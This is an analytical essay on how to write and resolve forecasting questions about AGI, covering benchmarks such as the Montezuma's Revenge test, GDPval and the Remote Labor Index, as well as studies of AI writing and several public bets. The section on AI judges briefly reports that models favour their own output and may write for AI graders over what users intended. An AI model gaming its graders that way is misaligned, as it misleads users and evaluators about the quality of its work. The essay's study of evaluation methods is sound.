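*Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1984 game in which the player explores an underground maze, collects keys and avoids traps. It became a standard problem in AI research because points are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error may play for hours without any feedback on whether its actions were useful. Specialised programs had explored the rooms years before 2026, but they needed far more than 100 hours of practice and could not hold a conversation or take an exam.

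In September 2026 the investor Joey Krug showed GPT-6 Astra playing the game, but he doubted that the run met all the question's detailed conditions. Several of them give reason for doubt. The system has to "learn" the game, yet a language model has probably read descriptions of every room before it starts. The system may use only visual inputs, so a scaffold that read positions from the game's memory, as Gemini's did in its Pokémon runs, would break the rule. The question also doesn't specify whether the system must reach all 24 rooms in one game or may count rooms from different attempts.

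The limit of 100 hours is ambiguous too. Language models are slow, so testers usually pause a game while the model decides what to do. If each decision takes five seconds and controls a quarter of a second of play, 100 hours of play requires 1.44 million decisions, which would take 2,000 hours. "Real-time play" could mean the 100 hours of game time or the 2,000 hours the model takes to decide.

Other evidence suggests the ability is within reach. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had the model play through *Portal*, a three-dimensional puzzle game. The run took 3,336 tool calls and would have cost $571.18 at list prices, though a $200 subscription covered it. *Portal* depends more on planning than on quick reactions, and the model had surely read guides to it, so the result doesn't settle the Atari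 test. But it suggests that a lack of careful attempts is a likelier obstacle there than the game's difficulty.

Forecasters on a separate Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), predicted when AI would learn the game in less than 30 minutes, a limit 200 times tighter than the main question's. At one point their median was 29 January 2026, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2025 to May 2027. There were only 61 forecasters, but they expected AI to meet this limit sooner than forecasters on the main question expected one system to pass all four tests.

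Under the older wording, the main question can resolve through a demonstration or through a confident, credible statement by the developer that its system meets the criteria. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to making that kind of statement when the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Such a general remark does not address the four tests. In a dispute, the question's author and two experts he chose would vote.

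### How the forecasts moved

Metaculus has a stricter question about the first "general AI system", which also has four tests and requires one unified system. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the Turing test lasts two hours, and the judges ask difficult questions and may send images and audio. The system must also control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions. It must average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. The last test uses APPS, a benchmark of programming problems.

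The forecasts for the two questions have moved in opposite directions:

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI (stricter) |
|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | August 2032 |

The October figures come from the question's own page, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), and the March figures come from Longterm Wiki. Over these five months, the forecast date for the weaker question moved almost six months later, so the expected wait stayed at about two years. An earlier forecast was 18 October 2025, according to *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the prediction site Manifold. One trader there bet on no because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system.

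AI improved a great deal while the forecast date moved later. The most likely explanation is that forecasters became less sure that anyone would run the remaining tests in the required form. Meanwhile, the forecast for the stricter question moved ten months earlier, but this change was much smaller than the forecast's uncertainty. In October, the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045.

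Despite their names, Metaculus's "general AI" question could resolve before its "weakly general AI" question. This could happen if a robot assembled the Ferrari before anyone properly completed the Atari test, because the stricter question has no Atari game. It also has no limit on the number of exams in the training data, and a single well-designed test can meet its Turing test requirement. Some forecasters may also be predicting when their own idea of AGI will arrive rather than when the criteria will be met, which would make the two dates look more sensible than the criteria justify.

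Neither question tests long tasks, so AI could pass all eight tests and still be unable to plan a party over four weeks. AI that can do most office work could also fail both questions if a chatbot refused to pretend to be human.

### A bet decided by its easiest milestones

The Barnett–Besiroglu bet was at the other extreme, because Barnett and Besiroglu would lose as soon as two of seven milestones occurred. They offered the bet in April 2022 in response to a LessWrong post that gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They bet Tomás B. $500 at even odds that fewer than two milestones would occur before 2026. They also bet Nathan Helm-Burger that fewer than two would occur before 2030, and stood to lose $500 or win $1,500.

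At these odds, the 2026 bet was worth making for the two men only if the chance that two or more milestones would be met was below 50%. If the milestones were independent and equally likely, each had to have a chance of less than about 23%. For the 2030 bet, the limits were 75% overall and about 34% per milestone. Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet, but he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average.

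The offer was therefore a poor test of the post it answered. One commenter objected that someone who believed the post's 30% claim could still reasonably refuse a bet that required 75% confidence in two milestones. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should have found them much more likely than AGI.

In a retrospective, Barnett went through the milestones one by one and was shocked by how poor his reasoning had been on almost all of them:

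| Milestone | Barnett's later assessment |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | Guessing already gives 25%, and the trend pointed to more than 90% within a few years |
| Training one model with over 10^30 operations or $1 billion of computing | Computing was doubling every six months, which would pass the threshold if it continued for another 3.5 years |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
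| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, with one answer each | Incorrect programs could pass the benchmark's tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | An expert may have exaggerated how hard this is |
| A robot that reliably washes and stacks dishes | Probably still a sound choice |
| Tesla's self-driving system making fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than this in a lifetime |

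The mistake with MATH was the easiest to avoid. Barnett had relied on other people, including the benchmark's creators, who said the problems were difficult. He downloaded the problems only after AI had made a large advance on them, and found some that ordinary mathematical software could solve. The previous best score, 6.9%, came from a version of GPT-2, a small and old model, so it was weak evidence of what larger models could do. He then lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet.

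Mistakes like this matter more when the required count is low, because a bettor can lose by misjudging any two items. Suppose two of the seven milestones each have an 80% chance of occurring and the other five each have a 10% chance. The two easy ones have a 64% chance of both occurring, and including the other five raises the chance of at least two milestones to only 77%. Being completely right about the dishwashing robot would therefore barely improve Barnett's chance of winning.

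The milestones also shared causes. Four of them measured how well AI answers written questions, and a fifth, the training run, would help bring about the other four. This dependence should have made Barnett and Besiroglu slightly less likely to lose their bet, since a slowdown would have delayed most of the milestones at once, but it could not help them when progress was fast.

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December. Barnett thought he had not yet lost, but that if he won, it would probably be on a technicality. GPT-4, which OpenAI had announced two days before his concession, averaged 86.4% on MMLU. The milestone, however, required more than 80% on every subject, so this single item contained its own "all" rule. A model with an independent 98% chance of passing each of the 57 subjects would have only a 32% chance of passing them all.

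By 2025 AI had passed the benchmark and mathematics milestones, but not the robot and self-driving car ones. If their opponents had needed every milestone on the list to be met, Barnett and Besiroglu would almost certainly have won the 2026 bet.

The concession was weak evidence for the original post, although some readers thought it proved the post right. The bet could never have supported short timelines much. Suppose somebody in 2022 gave short timelines a 30% chance, and expected at least two milestones by 2026 with 95% probability if timelines were short and 60% if they were long. Seeing at least two should raise her 30% only to about 40%, whereas seeing fewer would have lowered it to about 5%. Barnett moved his median date for AI radically transforming human life from about 2070 to 2047, and explained that he saw a large gap between good benchmark scores and effects on the economy.

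### The odds on Marcus's two lists

Forecasts on Marcus's lists show how much the probabilities for a lenient and a strict set can differ, even when the sets share tasks. On 6 January 2025, a week after the bet between Marcus and Brundage, Metaculus gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning, which requires AI to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. On the same day, the forecast was 96% that AI would do more than two of the five tasks on Marcus's 2022 list before 2030.

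The count rule explains only part of this difference. If the tasks were independent and equally likely to be done, a forecast of 96% for three of five would imply about 83% per task, and a forecast of 17% for eight of ten would imply about 60%. At 83% per task, the chance of at least eight of ten would be 77%, so the stricter count alone would lower the forecast by 19 percentage points. The remaining 60 points come from the prize-level tasks that Marcus and Brundage added and from a deadline two years earlier. The calculation is rough, because a shared cause would make the tasks dependent and change both figures.

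The forecasts for individual tasks show why the older list looked so easy. Besides the 99% for questions about a novel, Metaculus gave AI a 90% chance of converting mathematical proofs before 2030. If AI did both, it would need only one of the remaining three: understanding a film, writing a long program or cooking in any kitchen. A forecaster could have given AI no chance at the cooking task and still agreed with the 96%.

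These forecasts are almost two years old, and only 54 people had predicted the outcome of the bet. They do not reflect the Riemann proof or the other results of 2026.

### Definitions that require "most" tasks

Many definitions of AGI use a phrase such as "most cognitive tasks" instead of a numbered list. The best-known detailed version is from Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI* (2023) rates AI systems by performance and generality. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and her colleagues left open which tasks should count and what proportion of them an AI must do.

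This gap is hard to fill because tasks have no natural unit. Suppose an event-planning firm divides its work into ten kinds of task, and AI can do seven of them, such as writing invitations and drawing up budgets. It cannot negotiate with suppliers, calm an angry client or supervise the event. By this count AI can do most of the work. But if the firm divides the same work more finely, splitting supervision into five tasks such as checking the sound and directing the caterers, the same AI can do seven of 14, which is only half.

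Weighting tasks by time avoids this problem, since splitting a task into smaller ones doesn't change the total hours. It may also reverse the answer. If the three kinds of task AI cannot do take up 60% of the staff's hours, AI can do 70% of the kinds of task but only 40% of the work by hours. Weighting by pay gives a third figure, which is probably even lower if better-paid senior staff do the negotiating and supervising. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming humans at most "economically valuable work", which suggests weighting by value, but it gives no method for calculating that value.

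Weighting tasks by time or pay also has a drawback, because once AI does a task cheaply, people spend less time on it and pay less for it, so its weight falls. An AI system that took over all routine correspondence might appear to do a smaller share of the remaining work each year. Question writers can prevent this by using fixed weights from before the forecast, such as the hours people spent on each task in 2025.

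The difficulty of the standard also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. Most adults cannot write a legal brief at all, so beating the median adult at briefs is much easier than beating the median lawyer. DeepMind's levels compare AI with people who have the relevant skill. No human would qualify as a competent AGI by this standard, because nobody is better than half of all lawyers, half of all accountants and half of all film editors at their own jobs. A definition based on what one ordinary adult can do would be much easier to meet.

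These choices help explain why people can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. On the day Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, Marcus wrote that AI had done none of the ten tasks in his bet. Forrester, a research and consulting firm, announced in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra met a definition the firm had published 13 months earlier. That definition covers only the first of the firm's four stages of AGI.

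A forecasting question can define "most" precisely by sampling. The author names a published list of work tasks, fixes the weights and the group of people AI will be compared with, and draws 100 tasks at random after the deadline. If the chance of drawing a task is proportional to the hours people spend on it, the share of sampled tasks that AI completes is an estimate of the share of working time spent on tasks it can do. A result of 60 out of 100 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%, barely enough to show a majority. With 400 tasks, the interval would narrow to about 55% to 65%, but this would require paying for four times as many tests.

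## Judging usefulness and quality of writing

A random sample determines which tasks the AI has to do, but someone still has to judge whether it did each one well enough. It is fairly easy to check whether a citation in a legal brief exists, but much harder to decide whether the result is "useful", "engaging" or "Pulitzer-caliber".

### Why these words resist fixed criteria

People disagree about the quality of the same text. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 516 college-educated readers to choose between pairs of short literary excerpts. When the readers judged which excerpt was better written, their agreement had a kappa of 0.08, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If readers' choices overall split evenly between the two texts, this means that two readers agree 54%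 of the time. Readers with training in creative writing reached 0.41, or about 70% agreement on the same assumption.

Readers disagree partly because they look for different things. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, collected judges' written reasons for their choices. Ordinary readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and how easy a text was to follow, while experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. A smooth, clear but rather empty story could therefore be "engaging" to ordinary readers but not to experts.

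Standards also shift as AI work becomes common. A phrase may seem fresh in the first AI story someone reads and tiresome in the fiftieth. In the 2025 experiment, trained readers tended to reject prompted AI texts that detection software confidently recognised as AI, while general readers hardly did. Trained readers may have learned a chatbot's habits sooner, in which case general readers could become harder to please. AI's faults change too. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick writes that the new model's weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. Criteria written in 2024 might have banned invented facts and clumsy sentences, but a later system could avoid both and still produce dull writing.

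Finally, people may change their verdict when they learn that a machine wrote the text. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 writers after telling them that they had preferred AI excerpts to human ones. Some questioned their own criteria or expertise. Others came to believe that the value of writing lies in the process and intention behind it rather than in the quality of the text. The interviews don't show how many verdicts would have changed in a second vote. But a judge who values the human process above all can never call an AI book Pulitzer-calibre, however good it is. A question author can avoid this problem by recording the verdict before telling the judges who wrote what.

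### Famous works, prizes and sales

Question writers can replace a vague word with a named work that the AI has to match. Marcus and Brundage did something similar when they required obituaries as good as those in the *New York Times*, and Cotra had to find a standard for the film and the game among her ten tasks. A fixed comparison keeps the standard from drifting, because last year's obituaries will not change.

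Written works are hard to compare because they have many qualities. If the standard is *The Great Gatsby*, a judge has to decide whether a novel with a stronger plot and plainer sentences matches it. The judge also knows that critics admire *Gatsby*, and the AI has almost certainly trained on it. Comparing the AI's novel with 20 little-known novels from a single year would reduce the effects of reputation and training.

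Prizes have experienced judges, and anyone can look up the winner. But winning also takes luck. If a prize has 20 equally good contenders and an AI wrote one of them, its book has a 5% chance of winning. The organisers may also refuse AI entries. Failing to win is therefore almost no evidence against a book's quality, though a win would be strong evidence for it. Marcus and Brundage asked for "Pulitzer-caliber" books instead of an actual Pulitzer, which removed the luck but also meant that the prize jury would no longer judge the result.

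Sales show that people wanted something, though they also depend on price, advertising and the author's reputation. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that AI-generated books have already become popular on self-publishing marketplaces such as Kindle, but few critics would accept this as proof of literary merit. Sales are a better guide to usefulness. Mollick told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and created a service that would tell equipment sales representatives about planned park and water projects. Mollick can easily check whether it earns that much. If it doesn't, the research may have been poor, or it may have been excellent and the market too small.

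### Blind comparisons of AI and human prose

In a blind comparison, readers choose between two texts without knowing who wrote them. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the most informative experiment of this kind on literary prose. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual advanced degree in creative writing. Each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of acclaimed authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. For 30 of the 50 authors imitated, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the author's complete works.

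The 28 writers then served as judges, though never of their own excerpts, alongside the 516 general readers. Together they made 10,920 blind choices, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance. This table shows how often each group chose the AI text:

| Readers | Judged on | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI | Kappa (prompted, fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Writing quality | about 27% | 58% | 0.41, 0.67 |
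| MFA-trained | Closeness to the author's style | about 29% | 74% | 0.58, 0.54 |
| General | Writing quality | about 57% | 70% | 0.08, 0.12 |
| General | Closeness to the author's style | about 51% | 80% | 0.10, 0.26 |

The researchers report their main results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic. For trained readers judging the quality of prompted AI text, the ratio is 0.13, which they describe as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing. But the ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human text. If a share p of readers choose the AI text, those odds are p/(1 − p) and (1 − p)/p, so the ratio is

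(p / (1 − p))²

A ratio of 0.13 therefore means that readers chose the AI text about 27% of the time. The table's figures for prompted AI come from this formula, which also reproduces the researchers' probabilities for fine-tuned AI.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon, who used the same 28 experts and 131 ordinary readers, report stronger figures. Experts preferred human writing to that of prompted AI in 82.7% of cases, but preferred the AI's writing in 62% of cases after fine-tuning. The gap could come from a different way of counting. If three judges each independently prefer the human text 73% of the time, a majority of them will prefer it 82% of the time. Question writers should therefore specify whether a numerical threshold applies to individual votes or to majorities.

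The share of readers who chose prompted AI for quality was about 30 percentage points higher among general readers than among trained ones. Fine-tuning the AI raised the share among trained readers by about as much. So whether AI "writes better than trained writers" depended as much on who judged and how the model was set up as on which company made it. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of only $81 per author.

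Readers could recognise a chatbot's style, so the comparison was not perfectly blind. A commercial detector identified 97% of the prompted texts as AI but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers may have voted against some excerpts because they suspected a machine had written them. They may also have disliked the writing itself, which contained more clichés, but cliché density explained only 16.4% of the link between detection and their preferences.

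These results don't show that AI can write a good book. A 450-word excerpt can't show whether a plot holds together, and the human writers were imitating someone else's voice instead of using their own. The models are more than two years old, so the 27% figure probably understates what a current model can do with a prompt alone.

Earlier studies comparing AI and human writing disagreed, and the choice of readers explains much of the disagreement. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) cites one study in which ordinary readers preferred AI texts to work by canonical authors, including Shakespeare, and others in which experts consistently preferred human texts. It identifies two main types of reader, one of them made up mostly of non-experts who value readable prose and a varied vocabulary. A panel that mixes the two types can split nearly 50-50 between AI and human texts even when almost every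 member has a preference.

### Whether readers can tell the difference

Instead of asking which text is better, a question can ask whether readers can tell them apart. *Will AI convincingly mimic Scott Alexander's writing in style, depth, and insight*, a question on Manifold, required an AI to do this before 2026 with blog posts of more than 3,000 words. At least 30 readers who knew Alexander's work had to take part in one of three tests, and passing any one of them was enough:

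| Test | What the readers do | What the AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| A | Rate how likely it is that Alexander wrote each post, from 0 to 100 | An average rating of at least 75 |
| B | Say which posts Alexander did not write | At least 60% of readers fail to identify the AI post |
| C | Pick the genuine post in each of several pairs | At least 60% of readers are wrong in at least 30% of the pairs |

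The difficulty of these criteria depends on details they don't specify. In tests A and B, for example, readers see the AI post with "up to four" genuine ones. Suppose the imitation is perfect and readers know that exactly one post is fake. A sensible reader would then rate every post 80 if four are genuine, so the AI passes test A, but 67 if only two are genuine, so it fails.

Test B has a similar problem. If each reader picks one of five posts as the fake, guessing is right 20% of the time, but the AI can pass even if 40% of readers spot it. If there is only one genuine post, guessing is right half the time, and a perfect imitation has only about an 18% chance of fooling the required 18 of 30 readers. Test C is lenient with any reasonable number of pairs. Over ten pairs, a reader who picks correctly 70% of the time still has a 62% chance of making at least three mistakes, which counts as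 being fooled.

The question's author could decide whether a test was fair, which would probably have excluded the worst designs. The answer would be no unless somebody published the test and its results before the deadline. In July 2025 traders put the chance of a yes at 10%. That figure reflected both whether AI could imitate Alexander and whether anyone would test it properly. A trader could reach 10% by giving AI a 50% chance of being able to imitate him and a 20% chance that anyone would organise a proper test if it could.

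Even a fair test of this kind measures resemblance rather than quality. Readers might recognise the AI post by a single verbal habit and still think it the best of the five, or fail to recognise one that sounds exactly like Alexander but makes a bad argument. The question separately required "comparable" depth and insight, which brought back the vagueness the tests were supposed to remove.

### How GDPval and the Remote Labor Index grade work

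Two benchmarks apply direct comparison to paid work, with very different results. OpenAI built GDPval from tasks in 44 occupations. Kahn's *AI models are already as good as experts at half of tasks* describes one task, in which the model has to write a 3,500-word legal memo on a founder's plan to have the public company he controls buy a private company he owns. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index mostly from jobs that freelancers had already completed for clients.

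| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written by experienced professionals | 240, mostly past freelance projects |
| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Designs, 3D models, video and audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Who judges | Experts in the occupation, who rank unlabelled work | Three evaluators, by majority vote |
| Standard | As good as or better than a human expert's work | A reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's work |
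| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The February scores come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), which attributes the gap partly to the longer projects in the Remote Labor Index and partly to AI's weakness with images, sound and video. Later evidence makes the second explanation more convincing. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They failed at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes.

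The software also limited what the models could do. Brand and Burnham point out that the first agents had one hour per project and could not run Photoshop. The Center for AI Safety has since given agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticises the work before submission. With these changes, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Some of the rise from 2.5% therefore comes from better elicitation. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times that of the other two, because it costs more to run.

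The two grading standards differ as well. A GDPval score counts wins and ties, and GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties. Two equally good human experts with the same share of ties would each score 57% against the other, so the model was ahead of the experts on these tasks. But a client might still pay for some of the work that lost. According to Kahn, graders called 47.7% of GPT-5's losing work acceptable but subpar, and only 2.7% catastrophic.

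The experts who compare work for *GDPval* are not supposed to know which work is the AI's, but the work can contain clues. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, although each comparison took them more than an hour on average.

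*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, who took about 11 minutes per project. This is much higher than 71%, but nearly all the early work was bad, and two evaluators who each approved a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The best model now passes on 15.8% of projects. Random approval at that rate would produce only 73% agreement, so a new agreement figure would be far more informative. The researchers expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became more complex.

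Both benchmarks leave out much of what makes an employee useful. They provide complete instructions, allow no conversation with the client and exclude teamwork. A system could score 100% on either without being able to find out what a confused client wants.

OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, which has longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. Nobody can add that gain to the old 74%, because the tasks are different. Outsiders also can't repeat the test, since the tasks are internal.

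The Remote Labor Index is the better basis for a public forecasting question. Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* is settled by the highest official score by the end of 2026 and switches to a new version of the index if one replaces it. In February, traders put about a 75% chance on a score of at least 20%. Small differences between reports could still affect how such questions are settled. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, while the Center for AI Safety gives 15.8%, so the answer to a question with a 16% threshold could depend on which source it uses.

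### What a scoring sheet misses

A scoring sheet, often called a rubric, breaks quality into separate requirements. For a party plan, the requirements might include a correct guest list, a menu that avoids every guest's allergens and a total cost within the budget. The sheet shows the judges' reasons. It also gives partial credit, so it can show progress long before a system can do the whole job.

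Partial-credit scores are easy to misread. Google DeepMind and the testing firm Artificial Analysis created a benchmark called MKA, with 200 tasks based on the work of architects, doctors, lawyers and other specialists. In one task, the AI has to find inconsistencies between the floor plans, sections and elevations of a five-storey building. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 56.6%. That score is the average weighted share of the harder requirements it met. The share of projects it completed without an error could be much lower.

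Epoch AI's tests of its own work show how large that difference can be. For its Epoch Automation Reports, Epoch gives AI models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and grades them by the standards it applies to people. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% of the available marks, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In the November test, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, but no model met the standard for employees on any task.

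A model can have a high average score without fully completing any task. If a task has ten essential requirements and a model meets each with an independent chance of 82%, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. At 65% per requirement, it does so about 1% of the time. Hong also found that in research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. A checklist can easily miss these weaknesses.

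The 17-point gap also shows that models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in how useful they are at a particular workplace. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, so a forecaster who knew only the index would have expected them to be about equally useful to Epoch AI. One organisation's tasks aren't enough to establish which model is more useful in general.

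A sheet can also include a requirement that overrides the others. On Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal assignments, work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure, according to IBTimes UK. This rule would suit the legal brief task in the bet between Marcus and Brundage, and a similar rule about allergies would suit the birthday party.

Detailed scoring rules help less when the faults are matters of taste. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed scoring sheet for each project in the Remote Labor Index. They found that design work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, so they switched to a single overall verdict with a written justification. A short story could likewise satisfy every item on its sheet, such as a distinctive narrator, vivid images and a surprising ending, and still be tedious to read.

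### AI systems as judges

An AI judge is fast and cheap, and it can apply the same instructions to thousands of pieces of work. Patwardhan and colleagues trained one to imitate GDPval's experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

But a judge that works well on old models can fail on new ones, as the Center for AI Safety found. Its judge opened and inspected the files, then decided whether a client would accept the work. The researchers adjusted the judge until its overall approval rate matched that of human evaluators on four earlier models, then used it on two new models.

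| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge approved about 45 of Opus 4.8's attempts at the 240 projects, while human evaluators approved 20, so at least 25 of the judge's approvals were wrong. In a forecasting question with a 15% threshold, GPT-5.5 would have passed according to the AI judge, but human evaluators placed it at less than half that level. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is more suitable for comparing two systems than for deciding whether either is good enough.

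In one task, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. To notice this, a judge has to open the model in 3D software and inspect its geometry, and current AI systems are often bad at using such software. An AI judge therefore tends to miss faults in the kinds of work that AI does badly.

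AI judges may also have biases. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. The problem could grow if developers train models against AI judges, since the models may learn to write for the judge instead of the user. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, and that this may differ from what the user intended.

One compromise is to use the AI judge only for screening. Human evaluators could check all 45 projects it approved and a random sample of the other 195, to estimate how much good work it had rejected. With a sample of 40, they would judge 85 projects instead of 240.

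### Rewriting "AI can write a good short story"

The statement "AI can write a good short story" has no deadline, no success rate and no judge. If one good story is enough, somebody could generate 10,000 and publish the best. The following version uses a blind comparison, because a scoring sheet would miss too much and sales would depend on marketing:

> Will AI write good short stories by 31 December 2028? After that date, three literary magazines named in advance supply 40 accepted but unpublished stories of 2,000 to 5,000 words each. An assistant writes a one-sentence premise for each. An AI product that was on public sale by the deadline writes one story of similar length from each premise, for at most $50. Nobody edits the AI's stories or chooses between drafts. Five published fiction writers with no connection to the magazines read each pair without knowing who wrote which story, and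 choose the better one. The answer is yes if most of the five prefer the AI's story in at least 16 of the 40 pairs. If the organisers have not finished the test by 30 June 2029, they annul the question.

Using unpublished stories means that readers won't recognise them and the AI won't have been trained on them. The threshold of 16 wins reflects the view that a story can be good without being as good as the average published one. AI stories exactly as good as the magazines' would have a 92% chance of passing, while AI stories with a true win rate of 27% would have a 5% chance. A question writer who wanted AI to equal published writers could raise the threshold to 20, but an AI exactly equal to them would then pass only 56% of the time.

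The test needs 200 readings of a pair, which would cost about $6,700 if each takes 40 minutes and readers earn $50 an hour. At that price, someone is much more likely to run it than if the question required a published book or a prize.

After the rewriting, "good" means good by the taste of published writers and the editors of three magazines. General readers might well reach the opposite verdict, as they did on prompted AI in the 2025 experiment, so a question writer who cares about popular fiction should recruit them as judges instead. The standard can also change over time, because the magazines may accept different kinds of story in 2029. Using stories from 2024 would keep it fixed, but the AI might have trained on them.

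The test also makes the task easier for the AI by supplying a premise that has already led to a publishable story, whereas a human writer has to find a subject worth a story. In another respect the test is too strict. If a system wrote five masterpieces and 35 failures, the question would resolve as "no", although many people would consider the five masterpieces far more important than 40 competent stories.

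Judging the stories in separate pairs hides repetition. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite research showing that creative work becomes less varied when people use AI for it. Suppose 30 of the 40 AI stories end with someone finding a dead parent's letter. A reader who sees one or two of them may find the ending moving, but would probably find it less so after reading the whole set. The organisers could test for this by giving other readers ten AI stories in a row and ten human stories in a row, then asking which author they would like to read more of.

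## Who decides, and on what evidence

Even after five readers have chosen the better of two stories, someone still has to declare the answer to the forecasting question. That person checks whether the organisers followed the rules, decides what to do about anything the rules left out, and may have to give an answer even if nobody ran the test. People can disagree about the answer even when they look at the same evidence, as they did for three years over a $100 bet about five pictures.

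### Scott Alexander's image bet

In 2022 image generators were bad at compositionality, which means putting the parts of a description together correctly. When Scott Alexander asked OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, one result was half human and half raven. He expected slightly better models to fix such problems within months. A reader called Vitor thought AI would need a real internal model of the world to fix them, and in June 2022 the two bet $100 on who was right.

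Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of Alexander's bet with Vitor. On 1 June 2025, Alexander would choose the best image generator available, and it would produce ten images for each of five prompts. He would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images had the scene "correct in every particular". If he and Vitor disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide. Robots could replace the humans in the scenes because some generators refused to draw people.

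This table shows which prompts passed in each round, and who was judging:

| Prompt | Imagen, 2022 (Alexander) | Imagen, 2022 (Surge AI) | DALL-E 3, January 2024 (Surge AI) | Imagen 3, December 2024 (Alexander) | GPT-4o, June 2025 (Alexander and Gwern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth | No | No | No | No | Yes |
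| Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art: a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
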